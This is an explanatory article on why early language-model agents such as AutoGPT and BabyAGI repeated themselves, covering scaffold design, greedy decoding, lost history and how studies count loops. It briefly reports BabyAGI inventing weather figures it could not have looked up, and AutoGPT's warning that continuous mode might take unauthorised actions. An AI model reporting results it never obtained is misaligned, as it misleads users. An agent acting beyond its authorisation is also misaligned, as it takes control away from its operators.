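# Why early language-model agents repeated themselves, and whether training fixed it

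## How the first autonomous language-model agents worked

An autonomous language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search, and the program carries it out. The model then reads the result and writes the next action. A person sets the goal at the start and may do nothing after that. Two open-source projects brought the idea to a wide public in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT (at first spelled Auto-GPT), and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI. By September 2024, AutoGPT's code repository had 166,200 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But the runs often disappointed users. Many agents repeated the same search or kept rewriting their plan without acting on it, and some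 went on until the user shut them down.

### From predicting text to taking actions

Given a piece of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A reply of several pages takes several thousand repetitions of this step. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of writing. After this stage, the model is good at continuing documents, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

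Developers then tune the model for chat. People write good replies to sample requests and rank replies that the model produces, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. The result is a chat-tuned model, trained mainly to answer a person in conversation. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in early 2023, were both chat-tuned.

The software can pick each token at random, weighted by probability, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, an identical prompt gives an identical answer. On OpenAI's models, a setting named temperature controls the choice. Zero is nearly equivalent to greedy decoding, and higher values add more randomness. Early agents often ran at zero. AutoGPT's settings template, which users copied during installation, set the temperature to zero, as did the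 version of BabyAGI in the *BabyAGI User Guide*, part of the documentation for LangChain, a popular programming library.

A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit, called the context window, covers the prompt and the reply together, and was about 4,000 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo and 8,000 for the standard GPT-4. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has a record of its earlier actions only if a program puts that record back into the prompt, and the record has to fit within the context window.

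That program, called the scaffold, builds each prompt, carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results. An action is one command with its arguments, an observation is the text that comes back, and a run is one complete attempt at a task. The action history is the part of the prompt that records the run's earlier actions and observations.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues set out the basic cycle in October 2022 in the paper *ReAct* (for "reasoning" and "acting"). Their prompt contained a question and a few worked examples written by people. The model first wrote a "thought", a sentence or two on what to find out next, and then an action, such as searching Wikipedia for a name. The scaffold then stopped the model, ran the search and pasted the first sentences of the article underneath as an observation. The model read everything so far and wrote another thought and action. A run ended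 when the model wrote the action "finish" with an answer, or when it reached a fixed limit on steps. This didn't require a new kind of model, because thoughts, actions and observations are all text in one growing document, and language models already continue text.

### One cycle of AutoGPT

AutoGPT ran the same cycle with a much longer list of tools, open-ended goals and no worked examples. A complete prompt, dated 22 April 2023, survives on OpenAI's user forum in pradipsolanki595's *While puting AutoGPT's Master prompt in ChatGPT response generation goes infinitely*. The poster had copied it from an article by George Sung. The prompt begins by naming the model "Foo" and describing it as an AI that recommends tennis equipment. The goals are to find the three most suitable strings for a hard-hitting baseline player, write them to output, and shut down when done. The constraints include a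 ban on seeking help from the user and an instruction to save important information to files immediately, because "short term memory" is short.

The prompt next lists 21 commands, each with its arguments. These let the model search Google, browse a website, read and write files, run Python code, send a tweet, start other GPT agents and message them, or do nothing. The last command, "task_complete", shut the program down. The prompt then advises the model to criticise itself constantly, reflect on past decisions and use as few steps as possible, and ends with a template for the reply.

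All of that stayed the same from cycle to cycle. Below it, the scaffold added the date and time, then the line "This reminds you of these events from your past", followed by records of earlier steps. After each action, AutoGPT saved the model's reply, the result and any human feedback as a single record. It used an OpenAI service to turn the record into an embedding, as sudoapps explains in *technical dive into autogpt*. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the next call, the scaffold used the last nine messages as a search query and fetched the ten closest records. The "events" were therefore mostly the model's own earlier replies, chosen because they resembled what it had just been doing. On the first cycle there were none, and a prompt that LangChain logged from its own version of AutoGPT on 18 April 2023 has empty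 brackets there.

AutoGPT next added recent messages, newest first, until the prompt was full. The code, in `autogpt/chat.py`, reserved 1,000 tokens for the reply, which left 3,000 for the prompt under the 4,000-token limit that AutoGPT set for gpt-3.5-turbo. It trimmed the retrieved records only when they and the fixed text together exceeded 2,500 tokens, so in the worst case about 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, remained for recent messages. If the newest message was too long to fit, the code stopped adding messages, even if an older one would have fit, and sent the prompt without any recent messages.

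The prompt always ended with a request to choose the next command and reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. The tennis example included a sample reply. Its "thoughts" section contained a statement of what to do, the reasoning behind it, a plan (search the topic, browse specialist websites, consult a GPT agent if necessary), a line of self-criticism about checking sources, and a summary for the program to speak aloud. Its "command" section contained only a Google search for the best strings for such a player.

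Only the command had any direct effect. The scaffold printed the thoughts on the screen and kept the plan as text in the stored messages, but no code checked whether later commands followed the plan. To carry out the command, the scaffold first tried to repair the JSON if it was malformed, then ran the Python function that matched the command's name and added the result to the messages as an observation. It also added failures as observations, either as a sentence beginning with "Error" or as a notice that the command was unknown. Models invented command names often enough that the programmers kept a small table matching the usual ones to real commands, such as "search" to "google".

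In ordinary use, the program then waited for the user. In the project's early README, *Auto-GPT*, the user types "NEXT COMMAND" after each action; later versions accepted "y", or "y" with a number to approve several commands in advance. The user could also type feedback for the model. Continuous mode ran without waiting for the user, and the same README warns that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". A later version let users cap the number of cycles but set no cap by default.

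For most users, stopping in continuous mode therefore depended on the model writing "task_complete" at the right moment. *Conversational agent*, a lesson on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, lists letting the language model determine when to stop as the most popular stopping criterion. A model that never wrote the command would keep working, and keep costing money, until somebody pressed Ctrl+C.

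### One cycle of BabyAGI

BabyAGI kept a to-do list, and each cycle dealt with one item on it. The script was tiny. In the README of April 2023, Nakajima's *babyagi*, he counts 140 lines, of which 105 are code, and describes the whole as an infinite loop: take the first task from the list, have the model complete it, store the result, then create new tasks and reorder the list. LangChain's guide contains a full reimplementation, which comes down to this:

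```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat:
    task   = take the first item off tasks
    past   = names of up to 5 finished tasks, found by
             searching the store for the objective
    result = MODEL(do this task: objective, past, task)
    save task and result in the store

    new    = MODEL(create further tasks that do not overlap
             with the list: objective, task, result, tasks)
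    tasks  = tasks + new
    tasks  = MODEL(reorder, remove nothing: objective, tasks)
```

Each line with MODEL in it is a separate call with its own prompt, so one cycle calls the model three times. Each call receives only the information the scaffold puts in its prompt. The only action history given to the call that performs a task is the names of some finished tasks, without their results.

That call also has no tools. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's sample run, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco. In the second cycle, the model writes that it has gathered data and that temperatures will range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it writes that the range is 60 to 70. It had no way to look up either range, and the prompt for the third cycle did not include the answer from the second.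 The JavaScript edition of the documentation, LangChain's *BabyAGI*, similarly cautions that the agent produces a list of tasks but no concrete results, and then adds tools.

In the sample run, the list grows from one task to five and then to nine, while the task that would produce the weather report slips from third place to eighth. The run ends there because the guide caps it at three cycles. Without a cap, according to a comment in the code, it "will keep on going forever". Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* states that the process continues until the queue is exhausted or it meets some stop condition. In LangChain's Python version, an empty list would not end the program, which would keep looping with nothing to do. But the list seldom empties, because the prompts add tasks faster than the loop finishes them.

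### Which models, and when

AutoGPT and BabyAGI both appeared within about three weeks of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms, Richards created the AutoGPT repository on 16 March. Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* dates the release to 30 March, which is also the date the README gives for its demonstration video. Nakajima shared the original design of BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March, under the name "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent". The pared-down script followed in a repository that Ecosyste.ms dates to 3 April.

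OpenAI released function-calling versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 13 June 2023, eleven weeks after AutoGPT came out. It had trained them to recognise when a function described by the programmer would help, and to write the call to it in valid JSON. AutoGPT's developers adopted the feature quickly, and the July notes for version 0.4.5, in Significant Gravitas' *Releases*, list more accurate token counts for OpenAI functions. OpenAI had announced no such training for the models that people ran in March and April. The prompt was those models' only source of information about which commands existed, what arguments each took and how to write them.

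AutoGPT and BabyAGI could each run on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. AutoGPT's README describes the program as "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment", and the earliest script did use GPT-4. But access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface was still restricted, and the README offers a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without it. By the time the code had the form described above, the main loop used the model that the settings called "fast". This was gpt-3.5-turbo by default, so GPT-3.5 chose every action unless the user changed the settings. BabyAGI also defaulted to gpt-3.5-turbo, with other OpenAI models and Meta's Llama as options, although Belcic and Stryker describe it as typically running on GPT-4. Complaints from 2023 about "AutoGPT" or "BabyAGI" therefore cover at least two models of very different ability, and unless the user named the model, there is often no way to tell which one failed.

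### The puzzle

The loops were odd because the same models did well in conversation. ChatGPT could give reasonable advice on tennis strings in seconds, and the sample reply in the tennis example is a good first move. AutoGPT's prompt even included advice to reflect on past decisions and finish in the fewest steps. Yet many runs that began sensibly were repeating themselves a few dozen cycles later.

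People have offered four explanations. The first is that the scaffolds lost parts of the action history and had no reliable way to stop. Significant Gravitas traced most remaining issues to prompt generation and the memory system when announcing version 0.3.0. The second is that a model trained to predict the next token is very likely to repeat an action that already appears several times in its prompt. The third is that chat tuning had taught these models to answer people but had given them no practice in continuing from the results of their own actions. The fourth is that the models of early 2023 were too weak to keep a long task in order, in which case stronger models should loop less in the same programs.

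More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when someone runs the same model in a new scaffold or a differently trained model in the same scaffold.

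## What the loops looked like and how they are counted

People used the phrase "stuck in a loop" for several failures of the early agents. Some agents repeated the same command, and others cycled through several. Some wrote plan after plan without acting, and some kept going when there was nothing left to do. A program that searches a run for identical consecutive actions will find the repeated command but may miss the other failures. A loop rate, the share of runs that contain at least one loop, therefore means little unless the researchers say what they counted as a loop.

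### Four kinds of loop

In the simplest kind of loop, the agent repeats one call. Dan Corin described a case on 23 April 2023 in a post titled *Auto-GPT*. He had given AutoGPT goals about allocating an investment portfolio. It searched Google for the state of the financial market, searched again for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded a Forbes article. Then it repeatedly tried to download the same article, even after Corin typed in a request for mutual funds worth buying.

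In a cycle, the agent repeats a sequence of several different actions, so consecutive actions may never match. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes an unusually complete example in which GPT-3.5-turbo, searching a simulated bathroom for soap, opened the same cabinet five times and never looked in the next one.

Agents commonly planned without acting, and Corin ran into this as soon as he restarted AutoGPT with the same goals. It wrote a five-step plan, which began with analysing the portfolio and ended with evaluating its performance after the trades, and then chose the command "do_nothing". When Corin asked for some tickers worth investing in, it repeated the five steps word for word and chose "do_nothing" again. *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a related problem. The poster had asked GPT-3.5 to advertise a nonprofit, and it went through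 "Researching" or "Brainstorming for Key ideas" more than 20 times in a row, whatever the poster typed to move it on.

Endless research sometimes had a visible cause. AutoGPT's browsing command took a web address and a question, and returned an answer from the page. When Corin asked for dinner-party recipes, the agent found a suitable article but asked which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance. The article didn't answer that exact question, and the agent never moved on. In a simpler test, where the goal was to find one healthy recipe, it searched the same site a few times and then recommended a soup, but the link it gave didn't work.

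Failure to stop is harder to document from 2023 because many goals had no clear end. The nonprofit's campaign plan included continuous monitoring. BabyAGI is the clearest case because its task list seldom emptied. OpenDevin, a later open-source coding agent, also failed to stop. In the 2024 user report *OpenDevin keeps repeating the same words unnecessarily*, CreamyCappuccino typed "hi" to OpenDevin running on GPT-3.5. The agent began installing software and was still going at step 35, when the user shut it down.

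A cleaner measurement needs tasks with a known end point. *CostBench* (2025), which tests whether agents find the cheapest sequence of tool calls, has such tasks. It uses "extra calls" to mean tool calls made after the agent has reached the goal. In one example, the agent reaches the goal by step 3 but keeps calling tools.

### Two models look for a bar of soap

In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues compared 27 models under fixed conditions. Eight were commercial, and the other 19 had openly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters. The eight environments were a Linux terminal, a database, a knowledge graph (a large store of linked facts), a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, household tasks, web shopping and web browsing. They set the temperature to zero throughout and used a simple scaffold in the style of *ReAct*.

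In one text-only household task, the agent is in a bathroom with four cabinets, a countertop, two sinks and a toilet, and must put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. It has to use the "go to" command to reach a place before it can do anything there. Liu and colleagues printed the complete attempts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 at this task. Both were the June 2023 versions, which OpenAI had trained to write function calls, although AgentBench asked for actions as ordinary text.

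GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 21 actions:

```
 1       go to cabinet 1
 2       open cabinet 1
 3-6     close cabinet 1; examine cabinet 2;
         examine cabinet 1; open cabinet 1
 7-10    the same four actions
11-14    the same four actions
15-18    the same four actions
19-21    examine cabinet 2, three times
```

The first three actions are sensible. The model finds only a cloth in cabinet 1, closes it, and writes that it should look elsewhere. It then writes "examine cabinet 2" without going there, and the environment returns the observation that cabinet 1 is closed. The model writes an apology for the confusion, examines cabinet 1, writes that it is closed, and opens it to look for soap, but there is still only a cloth. Over the run it writes seven apologies and never writes "go to cabinet 2".

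The environment probably contributed to this. The household scaffold could replace an invalid output with the most similar valid action, as measured by word overlap (BLEU). For an agent standing at cabinet 1, the nearest valid action to "examine cabinet 2" would be "examine cabinet 1", which fits the observations. Under the instructions, "Nothing happened" meant that the action was invalid and the model should try something else. GPT-3.5-turbo never received that message. It received a description of the wrong cabinet instead, and it did not change its approach even though the description named cabinet 1 every time.

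GPT-4 began in much the same way but wrote "go to cabinet 2" after looking in the first cabinet. It checked all four cabinets, both sinks and the toilet without finding soap, then wrote that the task had failed. The environment had no command for giving up, so it returned "Nothing happens". GPT-4 then checked the toilet again and found the soap on the countertop. It took the soap to a sink, washed it and put it back. The whole task took 20 actions, while GPT-3.5-turbo had used 21 without leaving the first cabinet.

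Liu and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs can't show how often either behavior occurred. The scores suggest the contrast is typical, since GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of 50 household tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo in 16%. The scaffold dropped the oldest rounds from the prompt only when the history passed about 3,500 tokens, and the cabinet run appears short enough to fit. If so, GPT-3.5-turbo's prompt still contained all its earlier failures when it repeated them, unlike in an AutoGPT run where the scaffold has cut the recent messages.

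### What the turn limit measures

AgentBench's overall figures are less direct evidence about loops. Liu and colleagues sorted runs into five outcomes: completed, invalid format, invalid action, context limit exceeded and task limit exceeded. Exceeding the task limit was the most common way to fail. On average across the models, 67.9% of knowledge-graph runs and 82.5% of lateral-puzzle runs ended this way, compared with 22.1% of household runs and none of the card games. Across all tasks, the share was 24.9% for commercial models and 36.9% for open ones. It was 22.6% for GPT-4 and 32.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo, a much smaller gap than one would expect from their household scores.

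A run counts as "task limit exceeded" if the agent reaches the maximum number of rounds without solving the problem, or if it repeats itself for many rounds. An agent that asks 25 different, reasonable questions about a puzzle and fails to guess the answer therefore goes into the same category as one that asks the same question 25 times. Reaching the limit without looping is especially likely in the puzzles, because the instructions don't allow a player that can't find the answer to give up or end the game. The 82.5% therefore reflects the difficulty of the puzzles more than looping.

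The published version separates the two to some extent. There, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBench*, raised the number of models to 29, though the analysis of outcomes still covers 27, and added a measurement of repetition in the runs that hit the limit. These runs lasted 25.5 rounds on average, against about eight for completed ones. The measurement uses ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the wording of two texts matches in the same order. For a window of n rounds and a threshold t, it is:

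```
             runs with two replies in the last n rounds
             whose ROUGE-L score is at least t
P(n, t)  =  --------------------------------------------
             all runs that hit the limit
```

Liu and colleagues chose a window longer than two rounds to catch cycles. An agent that keeps entering a room, opening a drawer, closing it and leaving will not repeat a reply until the fifth round. They also cut each run at 3,500 tokens, before the scaffold began to drop old rounds, so that lost history could not explain the repetition. With a window of ten rounds and a threshold of 0.8, more than 90% of the runs contained a repeat. They concluded that repetition was the main cause of hitting the limit.

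That is good evidence that repetitive text was very common in these runs, but the test is too easy to pass for the 90% to serve as a loop rate. It needs only two similar replies out of ten, and short replies resemble each other even when the agent is making progress. GPT-4's successful search for the soap passes it. Near the end, two of its replies were "ACTION: go to sinkbasin 1" and "ACTION: go to countertop 1", both useful actions. They share four of their five words, in the same order, so the score is 0.8. Liu and colleagues measured this only in runs that hit the limit. A rate for completed runs would show how much of the 90% comes from the style of the replies.

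### Counting rules tried on both runs

Later studies mostly count actions instead of comparing whole replies, and many look for the same action several times in a row. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) counts a coding agent as "stuck in loop" when it takes the same action three times in a row, and uses this measure to compare models before and after they were trained on recorded runs.

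Setting the threshold at three identical actions is a judgement about how long a sensible agent would persist. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) justifies it by arguing that three identical attempts already go beyond normal human trial and error. The researchers used a string-matching script to find repeated actions, then checked by hand that the agent was at fault and not a broken website. Other papers set higher thresholds. The web agent in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) halts after taking the same action four times in a row on the same observation. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, requires five repeated actions.

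Other methods look back over the whole run. *DeLoop* (2026) treats a call as looping if any earlier call in the run with identical arguments returned the same observation. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of a model solving a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox, counts any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) also looks for repeated sequences of at least three steps, but calls one a cycle only if it occurs unusually often compared with the other sequences in the run.

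The two soap runs are short enough to check by hand:

| Counting rule | GPT-3.5-turbo (21 actions, failed) | GPT-4 (20 actions, succeeded) |
|---|---|---|
| Same action three times in a row | Loop, found at action 21 | No loop |
| Same action and observation four times in a row | No loop | No loop |
| Same action five times in a row | No loop | No loop |
| Earlier identical call returned the same observation | Loop, found at action 6 | Loop, found at action 17 |
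| Sequence of three or more actions appears twice | Loop, found at action 8 | No loop |

The consecutive rules miss the part of the run that any reader would call a loop. From action 3 to action 18, GPT-3.5-turbo repeats the same four actions four times, but no two neighbouring actions match. The rule of three detects a loop only because the model then writes "examine cabinet 2" three times in a row. AgentBench failed any household-task run with three identical outputs in a row, and the transcript ends there. If the model had kept repeating the four-action cycle until the round limit, every consecutive rule in the table would have recorded a run without loops.

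Looking back for identical calls finds the problem much sooner. This rule marks 14 of the 20 actions for which the transcript has an observation. It misses action 19 because "examine cabinet 2" now returns the contents of cabinet 1 instead of the message that it is closed, but the model had only left the door open that time and had made no useful progress. The rule also marks an action in GPT-4's run that moved the task forward. GPT-4 went to the first sink early on to look for soap and found the sink empty. It later returned with the soap, which it had to wash at a sink, and got the same observation.

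The repeated-sequence rule gives the answer a human reader would give for both runs, but it works less well when there are few actions to choose from. Suppose an agent picks at random among five actions. There are 125 possible sequences of three, and a run of 20 actions contains 18 overlapping sequences, which make 153 pairs. On average, about 1.2 of those pairs (153/125) will match, so a random run of that length will often contain a "loop", and longer runs will contain more. This makes one of the Lockbox results hard to interpret. Action loops were correlated with lower success (-0.69). Loops do use up the agent's budget of moves, but a failed trial may also contain more loops because it went on longer.

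These rules all miss calls that the agent has slightly reworded. To catch them, *CARE-PO* (2026) compares the sets of words in two calls using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier one, its arguments score at least 0.8 and its result scores at least 0.9 against some earlier result. Adding one word to a four-word search query gives 4/5, or 0.8, so the new query would still count if it returned nearly the same results. When the last three or more calls of a run are all near-duplicates, *CARE-PO* calls it a "tail repetition loop". The cabinet run qualifies, and even its new observation at action 19 has the same set of words as an earlier one.

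Counting near-duplicates by shared words can miss small but important changes. GPT-4 went to the countertop twice, and the two observations differed only in that the soap was missing from the second. They share 12 of 13 words, about 0.92, so the second visit counts as a near-duplicate. The run still has no tail loop, because GPT-4 washed the soap just before that visit and put it down just after, and neither action resembles anything earlier.

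Some researchers measure the share of actions that are repeats instead of the share of runs that contain a loop. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path between states of the environment and looks for a cycle that the agent repeats immediately. Its Loop Ratio is the number of actions in those repeats divided by all actions. If the four cabinet actions are the cycle, the second, third and fourth passes account for 12 of the 21 actions, or 57%. A loop rate would count the same run as one run with a loop. The names of measures can also be confusing. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* reports a "repetitiveness rate" of 79% for one agent, but explains that 21% of the agent's actions were repeats.

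### When repeating an action makes sense

An agent waiting for a long computation has to check repeatedly whether it is done, sending the same request and getting the same answer until the computation finishes. A coding agent that edits code and reruns the tests also sends the same test command every time. Even if the tests fail with the same message, the agent has learned that the edit did not work.

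The counting rules treat these cases differently. Waiting triggers both the consecutive rules and the look-back rule. Rerunning a test does not trigger the consecutive rules, because there is an edit in between, and it usually does not trigger the repeated-sequence rule, because each edit has different arguments. The look-back rule still counts it whenever the test result is unchanged. *DeLoop* does allow for retries that are reasonable because an earlier call gave a different observation. It collected 80 such "retry points" and tested whether training that discourages loops also discourages sensible retries. But a test that has failed in exactly the same way after every edit would not be a retry point.

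*LAMB* (2026) defines redundancy by what an action accomplishes. An action is redundant only if it reveals no new information, makes no change that matters to the task, and meets no condition for a later step. Identical actions in a row may be correct, according to the paper, when picking up several objects, mining, fighting or waiting in games, or when inspecting a place again after changing something. By this definition GPT-4's second trip to the sink is not redundant, because it had to be at a sink to wash the soap. Redundancy is also judged only on what the agent could have known beforehand, so the bar of soap being on the countertop does not by itself make GPT-4's search through the four cabinets redundant.

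It also covers waste that comparing strings would not find. An agent may keep searching after it has found the object, without repeating a single command. In *CostBench*, one agent calls a tool to settle a preference about tourist attractions and also calls a second tool that already includes that step. Recognising such waste requires knowing what the tools do and what the task needs, so a human or another language model has to judge it, and judges can disagree about borderline cases. Most published loop rates use exact matching, which anyone can reproduce from the recorded actions, although it misses some loops and counts some reasonable waiting as looping.

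## The view that the scaffold caused the loops

In AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the scaffold controlled almost everything about a run except the text of each reply. People who blame the scaffold argue that even a sensible model would repeat itself under those conditions. If the prompt contains no record of a search, running that search is a reasonable next step, however many times the agent has already run it.

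The argument points to four faults: no working stop condition, lost history, greedy decoding and poor feedback.

### No working stop condition

In BabyAGI, the problem is a matter of arithmetic. Each cycle takes one task off the list and adds some number of new ones, k, so the list changes by k - 1. If it starts with one task, its length after t cycles is:

```
L(t) = 1 + t(k - 1)
```

With k = 3, there are 21 tasks after ten cycles. In LangChain's sample run, the list grew from one task to five and then nine, which matches k = 5. With k = 1, there is always one task left. The list can empty only if the model adds fewer than one task per cycle on average.

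BabyAGI's code made it unlikely that the task list would ever be empty. The prompt for creating tasks instructs the model to write new ones and gives it no way to reply that none are needed. The program then turns every non-blank line of the reply into a task. If the model wrote "No further tasks are needed", that sentence would be added to the list, and the prompt for reordering the list includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". None of the three prompts includes a check on whether the agent has met its objective. The agent could therefore run indefinitely even if the model did every task perfectly. When LangChain packaged BabyAGI as a module, it still set no limit on cycles by default.

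AutoGPT did have a command for stopping, but in continuous mode nothing else ended the run if the model failed to write it.

Long runs also give loops more chances to start. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of entering a loop it can't leave. The probability that a run of n steps contains a loop is then 1 - 0.98^n, which is 18% for ten steps and 87% for a hundred. The same model would look far more prone to loops in continuous mode than in a short conversation, even though the chance per step was the same.

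This doesn't explain why a loop starts, though. A task list that grows forever could consist entirely of new and useful tasks. Without a limit, an agent that has begun to repeat itself will keep doing so, but something else has to cause the first repeat.

### Unbounded loops in later code

Programmers were still writing agents without working limits three years later. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for what they call infinite agentic loops, which are paths through a program that can repeat model calls, tool calls or other resource-intensive steps with no effective limit. A cap on turns, a timeout or a budget counts as a limit if it covers the whole repeated path, but an exit that depends on the model's output does not, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

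The program IAL-Scan analyses code without running it. It maps which parts of an agent can trigger which others, finds the cycles in that map, and checks each cycle for a limit. It flagged 340 possible cases of a missing limit in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14).

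In one of the confirmed cases, a project called LiteRAG, the scaffold can cause repetition directly. The program asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error without passing it to the model and repeats the same call until a plan parses. If the prompt is unchanged and the software uses greedy decoding, the model will return the same faulty plan each time. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a milder version of the problem. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on retries.

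The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. The real share is probably higher, since Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they checked the alerts from two other detection methods, which they ran only on the 264 projects that already had candidates. They never ran the agents, so the study doesn't measure how often these programs loop in practice, and it excludes agents that stall for reasons that aren't visible in the code. The study is good evidence that some projects still lack limits even though the major frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build scaffolds, offer them as standard settings. It is weak evidence about why agents repeat themselves, since an agent can also do that in a program with a working limit, and one that repeats a search 25 times before hitting a cap would not be counted.

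### Lost history

Losing the history could start a loop as well as prolong one. AutoGPT's prompt could have room for only a few hundred words of recent messages, so the model might have no record of an action from several steps earlier unless the similarity search retrieved it.

BabyAGI's code has a more basic gap. The prompt for creating tasks contains the last result, the list of unfinished tasks, and an instruction not to overlap with those tasks. A finished task is no longer on the list, so two cycles later nothing in the prompt shows that the agent did it, and the model can propose it again without breaking any instruction.

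The call that performs a task does receive the names of up to five finished tasks, but they are a poor record of the run because of how the scaffold selects them. It picks the tasks whose stored results are most similar to the objective. Neither the objective nor a stored result changes during a run, so each result's similarity score is fixed, and a task in the top five stays there until newer results with higher scores displace it. If the results arrive in no particular order of similarity, the chance that the latest of t results is in the top five is 5/t, which is 50% after ten tasks and 10% after fifty. By then the model reads much the same five names in every cycle, and the prompt omits the other 45.

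This is probably the scaffold view's best explanation for repeated work in BabyAGI, but it doesn't explain all the repetition even in LangChain's short sample run. Before the second cycle, the list included "Collect data on the expected precipitation for the day". During that cycle, the model added a near-duplicate, "Determine the probability of precipitation for the day in San Francisco". The older task was still unfinished, so the scaffold had included it in the prompt along with the instruction not to overlap. This is only one example, but a better memory would not have prevented it.

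### Greedy decoding

Losing history is more serious under greedy decoding. Suppose a scaffold includes only the last four messages in the prompt, and the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. With greedy decoding, those four messages determine the next action and observation, and so the next prompt. If the same four messages ever recur, everything that followed them the first time will follow again, and the agent will repeat that cycle forever, however capable the model is. A scaffold that keeps the full history avoids this problem because every prompt is longer than the one before it.

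AutoGPT did not quite meet these conditions. Its code put the current time, to the second, in every prompt, so two prompts in a run were almost never identical. OpenAI's models were also not perfectly deterministic at a temperature of zero. In practice, the argument has to be the weaker one that a few changed digits in the time will seldom change which command is most probable.

Greedy decoding can also turn a tendency to repeat into an endless loop. If a model always gives a 90% probability to repeating its last action, random sampling will produce nine repeats on average before the agent does something else, while greedy decoding will repeat the action forever. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues tested Google's model PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and found that the agent frequently repeated its previous thoughts and actions.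 In a footnote, they suspected greedy decoding and proposed beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one, but they didn't test it. Their hand-labelled sample doesn't give a loop rate either, because it groups loops with other mistakes under "reasoning error", which accounted for 47% of failures.

These runs are hard to explain on the scaffold view because they were short and the prompt contained the complete history. Even with the search it had just run in the prompt, the model gave the highest probability to running it again. Greedy decoding selected the repeated search, but the probabilities came from the model.

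More randomness doesn't necessarily make a failed run succeed, either. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a ReAct agent retry the HotpotQA questions it had failed, at a temperature of 0.7, and it solved none of them. The researchers counted correct answers, not loops, so the agent may have varied its actions and still failed. But a user who raised AutoGPT's temperature could not have expected that alone to get the task done.

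### Missing and misleading feedback

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can find out about it. When GPT-3.5-turbo was looking for the soap, AgentBench's scaffold probably replaced its invalid action with a valid one without reporting the change to the model. BabyAGI had no tools, so its model received no real observations.

Shinn and colleagues printed a run with a subtler problem, from ALFWorld, the household simulation that AgentBench also used. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then wrote "go to desk 1" to look for a lamp, and the environment returned "Nothing happens" because the agent was already there. The agent went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and wrote "use desklamp 1". It got "Nothing happens" again, then repeated the action with the same result. The environment returned the same message for two different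 problems, without identifying either. "You are already at desk 1" might have kept the agent in the right place, although the prompt did list the lamp among the objects on desk 1.

Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful. They observed that such results derailed the model's reasoning and made it hard for the model to recover.

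An experiment in *Reflexion* separates getting feedback from using it. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 hard programming problems in Rust and solved 60% of them in one attempt. When the scaffold ran tests the model had written and let it revise its code, but didn't have it explain what had gone wrong, the score stayed at 60%. When the model wrote explanations without any test results, the score fell to 52%, apparently because it kept changing code that was already correct. With both test results and explanations, the score rose to 68%. Eight points is only four problems, so the exact differences mean little. The results suggest that reflecting without feedback can do harm, and that feedback does little for a model that doesn't work out what it means.

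### Remedies that end a loop

If the scaffold causes loops, changing it should fix them. But most of the common remedies only end the loop, without getting the agent any closer to its goal.

A step limit is the simplest way for a scaffold to end a loop. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The limit did little harm, since only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer on HotpotQA, and 1.33% on Fever, had needed that many steps. When an agent reached the limit without an answer, the scaffold switched to a different method, in which the model reasoned through the question 21 times without tools and gave its most common answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 27.4% to 35.1%. The second method scored 33.4% on its own, so most of the improvement came from switching to a better method for those questions,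 and the limit only determined when to switch. On tasks that take hundreds of steps, a tight limit would also cut off runs that were going well.

AutoGPT required human approval by default, which works as a stop condition because a person can recognise a loop that no rule describes. A person can also type advice, but this did not change the behaviour of Corin's investment agent or the nonprofit's agent.

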